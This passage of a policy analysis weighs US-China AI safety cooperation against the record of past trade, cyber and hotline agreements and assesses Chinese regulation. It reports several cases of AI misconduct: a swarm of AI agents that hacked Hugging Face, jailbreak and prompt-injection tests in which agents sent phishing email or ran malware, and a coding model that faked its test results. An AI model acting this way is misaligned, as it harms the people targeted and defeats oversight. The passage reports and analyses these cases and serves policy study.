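Bad faith explains only part of the shortfall. Covid-19 cut tourism and business travel by 90% in 2020. The American energy industry told the Trump administration in the month of the signing that it lacked the capacity to meet the target. Bown thinks signing such an unrealistic agreement shows some bad faith on both sides. But China was never on pace even in the categories the pandemic spared, and the Congressional Research Service attributes part of the shortfall to Beijing's efforts to buy food and fuel from other countries.

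The rest of the deal better supports the claim that Beijing gives up little. China agreed to prohibit forced technology transfer, which it had always denied practicing. It promised to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express to operate in China, but did not promise to approve them. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts concluded that Chinese negotiators had deferred to future talks most of the issues behind the dispute, including state subsidies and theft of intellectual property. But China also removed some unscientific barriers to American farm exports, and Bown considers that part of the agreement worth keeping.

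The United States did not open an investigation into whether China had kept the phase-one trade deal until October 24, 2025, almost four years after the purchasing period ended (USTR, 2025). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge of noncompliance in February 2026 and told Washington not to "shift blame" (Wang, 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*).

The pattern may be repeating. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China was supposed to buy American aircraft and farm goods. By early September, Harding was citing reports that soybean purchases had only just picked up and that the Boeing order was falling apart because China feared depending on American maintenance and parts that Washington could later restrict. He saw growing evidence that China was not keeping its commitments.

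Neither set of purchases closely resembles an AI incident channel. Reporting an accident requires little money and depends on a few officials rather than the millions of buyers needed to purchase $200 billion of goods. The trade record is a better guide to how Beijing would treat a promise that is expensive to keep, such as a cap on training large models.

### The 2015 cyber agreement

The agreement Barack Obama and Xi announced on September 25, 2015, is the closest precedent for a deal on AI, because it covered secret conduct in a fast-moving technology. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for the purpose of "providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) also lists plans for a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on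 cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases.

The pledge was narrow. It left both countries free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces, and to steal from companies for military reasons. Whether a theft broke the pledge also depended on what the government knew and intended, which an outsider can rarely prove. Stolen designs for a navigation system, for example, might help a missile program, a civilian manufacturer or both.

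The United States put pressure on China before China made its promise. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, its first such charges against another state's personnel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for serious hacking. Shortly before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that the White House was preparing to use the order. Beijing then sent a senior delegation to Washington for four days of talks. Morrison writes that the threat of sanctions appears to have prompted the trip.

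The best-known evidence on what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful intrusions into networks in the United States and 25 other countries. Of the victims, 182 were American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. According to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), private security executives and government advisers concluded that China "appears to be abiding" by its pledge.

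The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with the whole fall. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced anything. FireEye's analysts considered the agreement only one point in a longer process, and they offered three other explanations:

- Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, while his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private jobs.
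- Security companies had published detailed evidence of Chinese hacking since early 2013, which embarrassed Beijing and gave Washington political support for a confrontation.
- The indictments and the threat of sanctions had raised the cost.

The analysts also noticed a further drop in hacking just before Xi's visit and suggested that someone may have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. That fits the critics' view that Beijing cares about appearances, but here that concern seems to have reduced hacking, at least for a few weeks.

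FireEye could count only the intrusions that its customers and investigations revealed, so hackers who became more careful would have dropped out of its figures while continuing to steal. Its analysts described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some of those intrusions may have been permissible spying on military projects, but others reached a healthcare organization and semiconductor makers.

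Later American findings are mixed. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies to steal trade secrets. That October the security company CrowdStrike called China the most prolific state-backed hacker of the first half of the year. But in August 2018 Michael Moss, a senior US intelligence official, told a Senate committee that Chinese cyber activity continued "at volumes significantly lower" than before the 2015 commitments. Morrison warns that the US government had published no official statistics that could settle the question.

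The dialogue attached to the agreement met in December 2015, twice in 2016 and, in a new form, in October 2017. It then seems to have lapsed, and Morrison suggests the trade dispute may have been the cause. The United States justified its tariffs partly by its findings that the theft had continued, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. Cheating probably spoiled relations, and worsening relations probably also removed the reason not to cheat.

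Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and he sees its failure as a warning for AI. This is a fair criticism of the text but too harsh on the whole episode, because Chinese hacking of American companies apparently fell substantially and was still lower three years later. The promise was part of a campaign of charges, exposure and threatened sanctions, and no one can separate its effect from theirs. The case is therefore little evidence that talks work alone, but it is evidence against the claim that Beijing never changes its conduct after an American demand.

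### Calls that nobody answered

Military and presidential hotlines have the worst record, which bears directly on the AI incident channel. In 1997 Bill Clinton and China's president, Jiang Zemin, announced a direct line to let them confer "at a moment's notice". On May 7, 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Clinton wanted to explain and to ask for help restraining the crowds that had trapped the American ambassador in Beijing, but Jiang did not take the call. The following Monday, Jiang spoke to the Russian president on the line between Moscow and Beijing (Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999)).

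Accounts of the episode often stop there. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), for instance, uses it as its example of a "patchy track record" and says only that American officials could not reach their counterparts. But Jiang spoke to Clinton a week after the bombing, on the night of May 14, and Clinton apologized again and promised an investigation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference*, 2000). Although the line failed as a way to confer at a moment's notice, it still helped end the quarrel.

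Two years later, on April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island and had to land in China. The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, recounts from George W. Bush's memoir that he tried about 12 times to reach Jiang over "several agonizing days." Michael Green, who later advised Bush on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor in *US-China conundrum* that "everything suggests we are no better off 20 or 25 years later."

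The Chinese scholar Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, blames both governments for turning the 2001 collision into a larger crisis. Bush made a strongly worded public statement and the US Navy sent three destroyers to the South China Sea, while Beijing was slow to release the crew. Wu also faults both governments over the 1999 embassy bombing, saying that Washington responded slowly and inadequately and that Beijing embraced a theory that the bombing was deliberate. An answered call would have prevented only some of these problems.

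The two defense ministries have had a separate line since 2008, on which one side asks for a conversation and the other has 48 hours or longer to reply. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Navy adviser, recalled that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officers from the two sides spoke about 24 hours later. The delay was alarming for the crew, but a reply within a day would have met the terms of the 2008 arrangement.

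The best-documented refusal came on February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's Defense Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report, quotes David Sedney, who negotiated the defense link for the United States. He said Chinese staff would answer test calls and accept holiday greetings, but when Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff would promise to check with their leaders and "Nothing would happen."

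So the equipment worked, and the refusals were political. Chinese officials on the hotline have little authority to speak before their leaders have conferred. Some of those leaders also think a hotline lets Americans provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences. In a 2023 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Kevin Chen adds that a 2020 Chinese military strategy text advises using unavoidable crises for political gain. An officer who follows that advice may think answering early gives up an advantage.

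### Suspended dialogues

Beijing has also shut down regular meetings to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and its climate talks with the United States. It also canceled that year's talks on safety at sea, which were meant to prevent accidents between the two navies. Chinese delegates had also missed the 2020 round because of a dispute over the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described another failed attempt at military talks, in which Chinese media accused US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin of breaching protocol by not asking to meet Chinese Defense Minister Wei Fenghe.

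This part of the futility argument has the most evidence behind it. Climate change had nothing to do with Pelosi's trip, and China gained no environmental benefit from the suspension. If Beijing will stop discussing a shared danger to punish an unrelated American decision, it could do the same with AI, and the next visit or arms sale involving Taiwan would be an obvious occasion.

Suspensions have seldom been permanent, though. When Biden and Xi met in November 2022, three months after Pelosi's visit, their governments said they would resume a range of the dialogues. Washington, like Beijing, sometimes treats a meeting as a favor it can withdraw. After the balloon disrupted the relationship again, the United States canceled a trip to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken that both sides had hoped would improve relations.

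### Cases in which contact helped

Wu's account of the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis is the best counterexample. China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan before the island's presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Beijing announced the date, place and nature of each exercise and privately assured Washington that its forces would not attack the small islands Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. On March 8 the US national security adviser, Anthony Lake, spent a day with a visiting Chinese deputy foreign minister. American officials also told Beijing that the carriers would stay out of the strait. Wu credits these messages with reducing the risk that either side would misjudge the other. The carriers were also a warning and may have influenced Beijing as much as the reassurances did.

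Beijing has taken some urgent calls too. In 1998 Clinton used the presidential line to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The call went through, but Pakistan tested anyway. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that the US government was stable and had no plan to attack China. They spoke for more than an hour. RSIS attributes Li's willingness to talk largely to uncertainty in Beijing about where American politics was heading.

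China changed its law to keep a promise about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, so that chemists could no longer evade the rules by slightly altering a molecule. The controls took effect on May 1, 2019, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply. But the promise did not cover the drug's ingredients. Chinese suppliers sold these to Mexican cartels, which made the fentanyl, and American overdose deaths continued to rise for several years. China suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022, as part of its response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and restored it after the Woodside summit of November 2023.

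Biden and Xi reopened military contacts at the same summit. The two countries' top generals spoke by video in December 2023, and their defense ministers met in Singapore in May 2024. In November 2024 the Chinese minister declined to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, at a conference in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Contact at the highest level had lasted about a year before a political dispute interrupted it again.

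### How far the record supports a general rule

In 1999, 2001, 2009, 2022 and 2023, Chinese leaders or officers refused or delayed American calls during a confrontation for which Beijing blamed the United States. Five cases in 24 years are few, but they occurred under three Chinese leaders and four American presidents, so a clash of personalities cannot explain them. American officials have little reason to expect an immediate answer in the first hours of the next military confrontation.

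This rule is much harder to extend to AI accidents. News organizations report refused calls during a crisis but seldom report quiet exchanges that prevented one, so the known cases probably make the channels look worse than they are. Most of the refusals also concerned American forces near China, and answering might have seemed to accept their right to be there. An AI accident need not raise that issue. A line set up in 2015 for problems in orbit may be more like the AI channel than the defense link, since it also deals with technical hazards.

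Who is to blame and who needs information may matter more than the subject. According to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If a similar swarm had attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might have blamed Washington and refused to talk, as it did over Belgrade. But it would also have urgently wanted to know whether the US government had ordered the attack and how to stop it, which is closer to Li's position in January 2021. The record therefore contains precedents for both refusing and talking. If the dangerous system were Chinese, the United States would need the information, and Beijing would have to decide whether to admit a failure. Its slow and incomplete answers about the balloon before the Americans shot it down are a discouraging precedent.

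An unreliable channel can still be worth having. If Beijing answered only one urgent AI call in four, the United States would have one useful conversation it would otherwise have lacked, and the channel would need only a small staff. This holds only if American officials prepare to handle the incident alone. A channel could do harm if they delayed their own defenses while waiting for a reply, or if they took silence as proof of guilt when Chinese officials were waiting for permission to speak.

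The value of a late answer depends on the purpose of the call. A reply after 48 hours, which the 2008 military arrangement allows, would be too late to stop a cyberattack that spreads in minutes. But it could still come in time to keep one government from retaliating against the other for something neither had ordered.

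## Does Beijing take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

Chinese officials are more likely to answer a call about an AI accident if their leaders fear such accidents. Beijing's statements about AI safety have three common explanations. Beijing may share the worry that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. It may be using the language of safety to gain international standing or to get chip controls loosened. Or it may care about AI safety but use the term mainly to mean public order, cybersecurity and independence from foreign technology.

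| Hypothesis | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared concern | Officials warn their own colleagues as well as foreigners. Regulators make developers test for help with weapons and for loss of control, even at some cost to industry. |
| Safety as a bargaining tool | Officials warn mostly foreign audiences and attach requests about chips. Rules at home stay weak. |
| A different meaning of safety | Regulators are strict, but mainly about political content, fraud and data. Officials rank social disorder above human extinction. |

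The evidence, especially on what regulators enforce, best fits the view that Beijing means something different by safety. Signs of shared concern have multiplied since the summer of 2026, though mostly in written statements. Bargaining explains some of China's diplomacy, but not why the Party warns its own members. More than one of these explanations can be true, because the Chinese government includes a security ministry, a planning agency and diplomats, who all have different jobs.

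### One word for safety and security

English speakers often separate AI safety (preventing a system from doing unintended harm) from AI security (protecting it from theft and attack). A Chinese official can use one word, *anquan*, for both, and the same word appears in the Chinese phrase for "national security".

Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to this subject. He urged countries to "ensure that AI is secure and controllable", in the translation used in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). "Safe and controllable" would be an equally good translation.

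The phrase can mean protecting users and the public from models that help fraudsters or act against the wishes of the person running them. It can mean protecting the Party from models that produce content it considers subversive. It can also mean protecting China from foreign technology that another government might use to spy or might cut off. Xiao gives an example of this last meaning. The Chinese technology company Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in it.

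Washington also mixes the two ideas. The Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and Xiao notes that both place safety firmly within national security. Still, the double meaning is a practical problem for negotiators. Both governments could endorse a sentence about keeping AI safe while the Americans have biological weapons in mind and the Chinese are thinking partly of political speech. A Chinese delegation could sincerely present its content filters as a safety measure.

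### Warnings in the Party's own journal

The best evidence of shared concern is *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay published on November 16, 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The author, who signs as Qing Yuan, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan warns, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The essay argues that no country can handle such risks alone.

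Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays his judgment with several cautions. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

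The essay still counts against the view that Beijing talks about safety only to impress foreigners, because *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials. Eleven days later, the journal's website ran an excerpt that included the warning about human survival, so printing it was not an editor's oversight.

*Qiushi* has also changed its tone. In the spring of 2025 it described artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, as a tool for human benefit, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the journal's website published a commentary by Zhong Yan titled *Who Will Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (2026). Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control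 completely, along with the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhong concluded that more and more people consider the risk real, but blamed the incident on America's market-led policy and said that refusing to develop AI was not an option. Zhong could believe in the danger and still use it against a rival, so the criticism of Washington does not show that the concern is insincere.

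Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the danger the essay describes. The essay calls for safety red lines, risk warnings and emergency response systems, and for keeping AI under human control. But it advises governments to start by cooperating on "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It argues that rival blocs cannot reach a full consensus soon and need to build trust first. That order is defensible if catastrophe is far off, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that frontier models are already slipping out of human control.

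Other senior officials rank the dangers differently. On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI that worried most about damage to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare". Cyberthreats that make it easier to harvest personal information came second. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. His ministry's job is to protect the state from spies and subversion, so his list partly reflects its work. But the list is also what one would expect if *anquan* meant, above all, the stability of Chinese society and the state.

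Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, why Chinese leaders might take longer to reach the conclusions common in Silicon Valley. He said Americans tend to interpret each safety incident or solved mathematics problem as a sign of whether AGI is close, while China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries and judge new evidence without AGI in mind. If he is right, their views could change with events, and the Hugging Face break-in may already have influenced them.

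### "Fear-mongering" and the suspicion of containment

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow frontier development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, in the wording of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese report, he objected to people "spreading various threat narratives", which is a little less dismissive because it criticizes how people describe a threat.

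The remark is weaker evidence than it seems that Beijing does not take the danger seriously. Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation by Chinese companies, and he described China's Communist Party as the main limit on how far America could slow down. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) note in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had all raised the idea of slowing down in June and July. Those statements got some coverage in China but no official reply.

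This comparison suggests that Beijing was answering the proposals aimed at China more than the warning about AI. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei's September essay also had the backing of three chief executives and came less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. But state media were willing to report the same fears about AI, which supports this reading. On September 10, four days before Guo's remark, the website of a Party newspaper ran a Global Times report of warnings by three Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade (Cowhig 2026, in *2026*, a translation blog).

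Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" full of provisions for containing China. It and China Daily argued that under his plan the US would first hold Chinese companies back, then use the resulting lead to write global rules without China. Other Chinese commentators are also suspicious of official talks. Before the September summit, Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, wrote that Washington was using the dialogue to push through rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage (Asia Times summarizes the column). Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, thinks the policies of three American administrations share the premise that China is the United States' most important strategic competitor in AI. The university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, traces the US campaign back to the first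 Trump administration's restrictions on the telecom company Huawei.

The fear of containment has some basis. Washington restricts chip sales to slow Chinese AI, and Amodei openly proposed using the resulting lead. A Chinese official could believe that AI might escape control and still refuse a slowdown that would leave American companies permanently ahead. A refusal to slow down is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing believes. American officials such as Banks also take the danger seriously and insist on staying first.

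Chinese opinion outside the government is closer to doubt than to rejection. Zhuang and Sheehan found many people in China's technology and policy circles who questioned Amodei's motives or thought his plan unworkable. Some influential policy experts told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one possible response. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, and people who agree to talk to an American think tank may be more worried than their colleagues.

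### Chips and international standing

Some evidence supports the view that Beijing uses safety as a bargaining tool. After the May summit in Beijing, analysts at Fudan University wrote that chips were the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Xiao suggests that Washington could help the talks by not announcing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Neither Xiao nor the Fudan analysts speak for the government, but both link good safety talks to American restraint in restricting technology. Xi himself reportedly asked for looser chip controls in September.

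China's handling of the H200 chip fits that explanation less well. In May 2026 Washington reportedly cleared companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any by late that month. Trump said Beijing had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan analysts blamed American conditions, including giving the US government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing. They wrote that China was unlikely to build critical computing facilities on foreign supplies it considered insecure. A government that mainly wanted American chips would probably have allowed the purchases, while one that wanted the controls abolished or feared hidden backdoors might well have held out. Fear of backdoors is a form of *anquan*.

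It is easier to see that China wants international standing. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025). The organization opened in Shanghai in 2026. Chinese officials present it as a response to poorer countries that want a share in AI and a say in its rules. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI startups and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

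Some people in Washington see the organization as China's reply to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. Xi was plainly complaining about the United States when he said at the July 2026 conference that no single nation should dominate AI and objected to "overstretching" national security, in remarks reported by Ng and Chan of the Associated Press.

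Computing power, training and inexpensive applications could win China influence and customers in poorer countries, and those countries may benefit a good deal. But this help would do little to reduce the risk that a frontier model escapes its developers' control, since nearly all such models come from American and Chinese companies. The organization is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants a larger role in setting the rules, but weak evidence about whether Beijing fears a catastrophe. It could still improve safety if Beijing used it to spread incident reporting or testing methods.

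### What officials promise and what regulators enforce

China's official guidance on AI covers many of the dangers that worry American researchers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies released in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, names loss of human control as a risk. It also warns that AI could help people acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese technical experts had therefore identified these risks well before the 2026 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

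The binding rules focus on what models tell the Chinese public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also show that the model declines at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state. Other categories include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.

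A company that fails to meet these rules cannot legally launch its service, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese safety rules are only for show. Yet the 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A laboratory could build a system that was very good at hacking and use it internally without ever coming under the measures. That gap is much easier to explain if regulators mainly fear harmful speech than if they mainly fear loss of control.

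New legislation might close the gap. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI law and on safety standards covering a system's whole life. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks more closely and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try things out under supervision and lighter rules. Wang said that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone and called for joint standards and shared warnings about vulnerabilities.

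A duty to disclose incidents would help the incident channel, because Chinese officials can warn Washington only about accidents they know of. So far the duty is only planned. The same agency had already promised on July 31 to speed up the AI law, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. In November, Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI, although the State Council had put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023. Wang also stressed support for data, computing power and open development, so a law could promote the industry more than restrain it.

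The text of the law, when it appears, will be a better guide to Beijing's views than any speech. If it requires companies to test their models, even those used only internally, for loss of control and the ability to help with weapons, that would be strong evidence of shared concern. If it extends the existing content rules and leaves the dangers of frontier models to voluntary guidance, it will support the view that Beijing means something else by safety.

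### What Chinese developers test and publish

Some Chinese researchers test for the same extreme dangers as their American counterparts. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested recent models for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, among other things. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

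That work shows that Chinese institutions have the skills to discuss loss of control with Americans in technical terms, but not that companies follow the framework when they release a model. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, with no regulator to enforce them.

Company leaders have meanwhile become more open about very ambitious goals. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI. Z.ai, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of AI improving itself "very plain". Such remarks lead jacquesthibs to conclude that Chinese companies expect human-level AI but have thought less about systems far beyond it.

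Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and security. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to develop slowly through robots and experience of the physical world. People who expect slow progress have less reason to prepare for a sudden loss of control.

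Individual researchers can be worried and keep building anyway. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level software at DeepSeek, published a blog post predicting that AI would soon do his job as well as he could. He wrote that other companies' models would end his career even if he refused to help, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, also quotes him as saying that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide advanced AI openly and cheaply. He fears that a few American companies will control the technology, so he sees releasing open-weight models as a safety measure, though many American safety researchers would call this a risk.

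### How Chinese models perform on safety tests

Outside testers have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one test it made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

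The evaluators also tested agents, models that carry out tasks such as reading email and running software. They hid malicious instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or ran malware. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate Party narratives as the American models.

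The Commerce Department also enforces chip controls on China, so it has an interest in unfavorable results. But private testers had found something similar. In January 2025 researchers at the American technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania took 50 harmful requests at random from a public collection called HarmBench and disguised them with an automated method. The requests included cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activity.

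| Model | Developer | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google (US) | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI (US) | 26% |

DeepSeek did worst, but Meta's model was almost as easy to misuse, and American developers' models differed from each other far more than DeepSeek's differed from Meta's. The two weakest models were also the two open-weight ones. Nationality therefore explains only part of the difference, and how much a company invests in safeguards seems to matter at least as much.

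DeepSeek's account helps explain the gap. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that adding the company's risk control system improved it. That system filters conversations on DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. A Chinese regulator who checks the service may therefore see a much safer product than the one a user in another country can install.

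Both outside tests are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash, so the figures don't measure current Chinese models. They do show what DeepSeek had worked on by 2025. Its models repeated the Party's narratives fairly reliably, as Chinese rules encouraged, but did little to resist people who wanted help with a crime. Haste and a smaller safety budget could explain the weak resistance, even if Beijing gave no guidance. Even so, Chinese regulators let DeepSeek operate at home while it offered a poorly protected model to the rest of the world.

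## Would safety talks give China technology it lacks?

American developers have mostly put more work into safeguards than Chinese developers have, so the United States would probably teach more than it learned in an exchange on AI safety. Critics worry that some of those lessons would make Chinese models more powerful as well as safer. Senator Blumenthal briefly raised a version of this objection when he warned about intellectual property theft, but he did not say what China would take or how.

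A critic can make the objection precise by naming something Chinese developers don't know, how they could learn it at a meeting, and what they could then do with it. Suppose an American engineer mentions at a workshop that a certain training method stopped a coding model from faking its test results. A Chinese laboratory could try the method and get a model that works reliably for longer without supervision. The safety technique would then also have improved the laboratory's product, which the Chinese armed forces could use.

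A remark about which approach worked can be valuable even without technical detail. Laboratories rarely publish failed experiments, so a rival who hears it can stop funding the alternatives. Small hints could also add up over several meetings. Sending engineers instead of diplomats, as many supporters of the talks recommend, increases this risk because engineers know the methods they might reveal.

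At least one Chinese participant in unofficial talks has asked directly for American technology. In spring 2026, at a closed-door Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos. Anthropic, which was withholding the model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws, refused. According to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of New York Times reporting, the request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

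The episode supports the critics' view that Beijing may treat such meetings as a chance to acquire technology. But a company can easily refuse a request for access, whereas a careless remark is harder to prevent. No leak through a careless remark at an AI safety meeting is publicly known, though such leaks would rarely come to light.

### Why safety knowledge can be dual-use

The usual example of a dual-use safety method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers developed RLHF partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn erratic text generators into popular assistants. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from one more than 100 times its size. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety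 Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls such side effects "capability externalities".

Methods that train models to follow instructions, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), are common because a model that ignores instructions is bad at most jobs. An army planning supply routes needs a model that does what it is told, just as a hospital does. Chinese developers have used RLHF for years, so there is no longer any point in keeping it secret. The worry is about any later discoveries that American laboratories have not published.

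Tests for dangerous abilities create a different problem, because the methods used to run them can also improve a model for other purposes. A model may have abilities it doesn't show when asked plainly, so evaluators use elicitation, which means prompts, tools or extra training that bring out its best performance. Researchers found, for instance, that the instruction to "think step by step" made language models much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a scored test for that ability to measure their progress.

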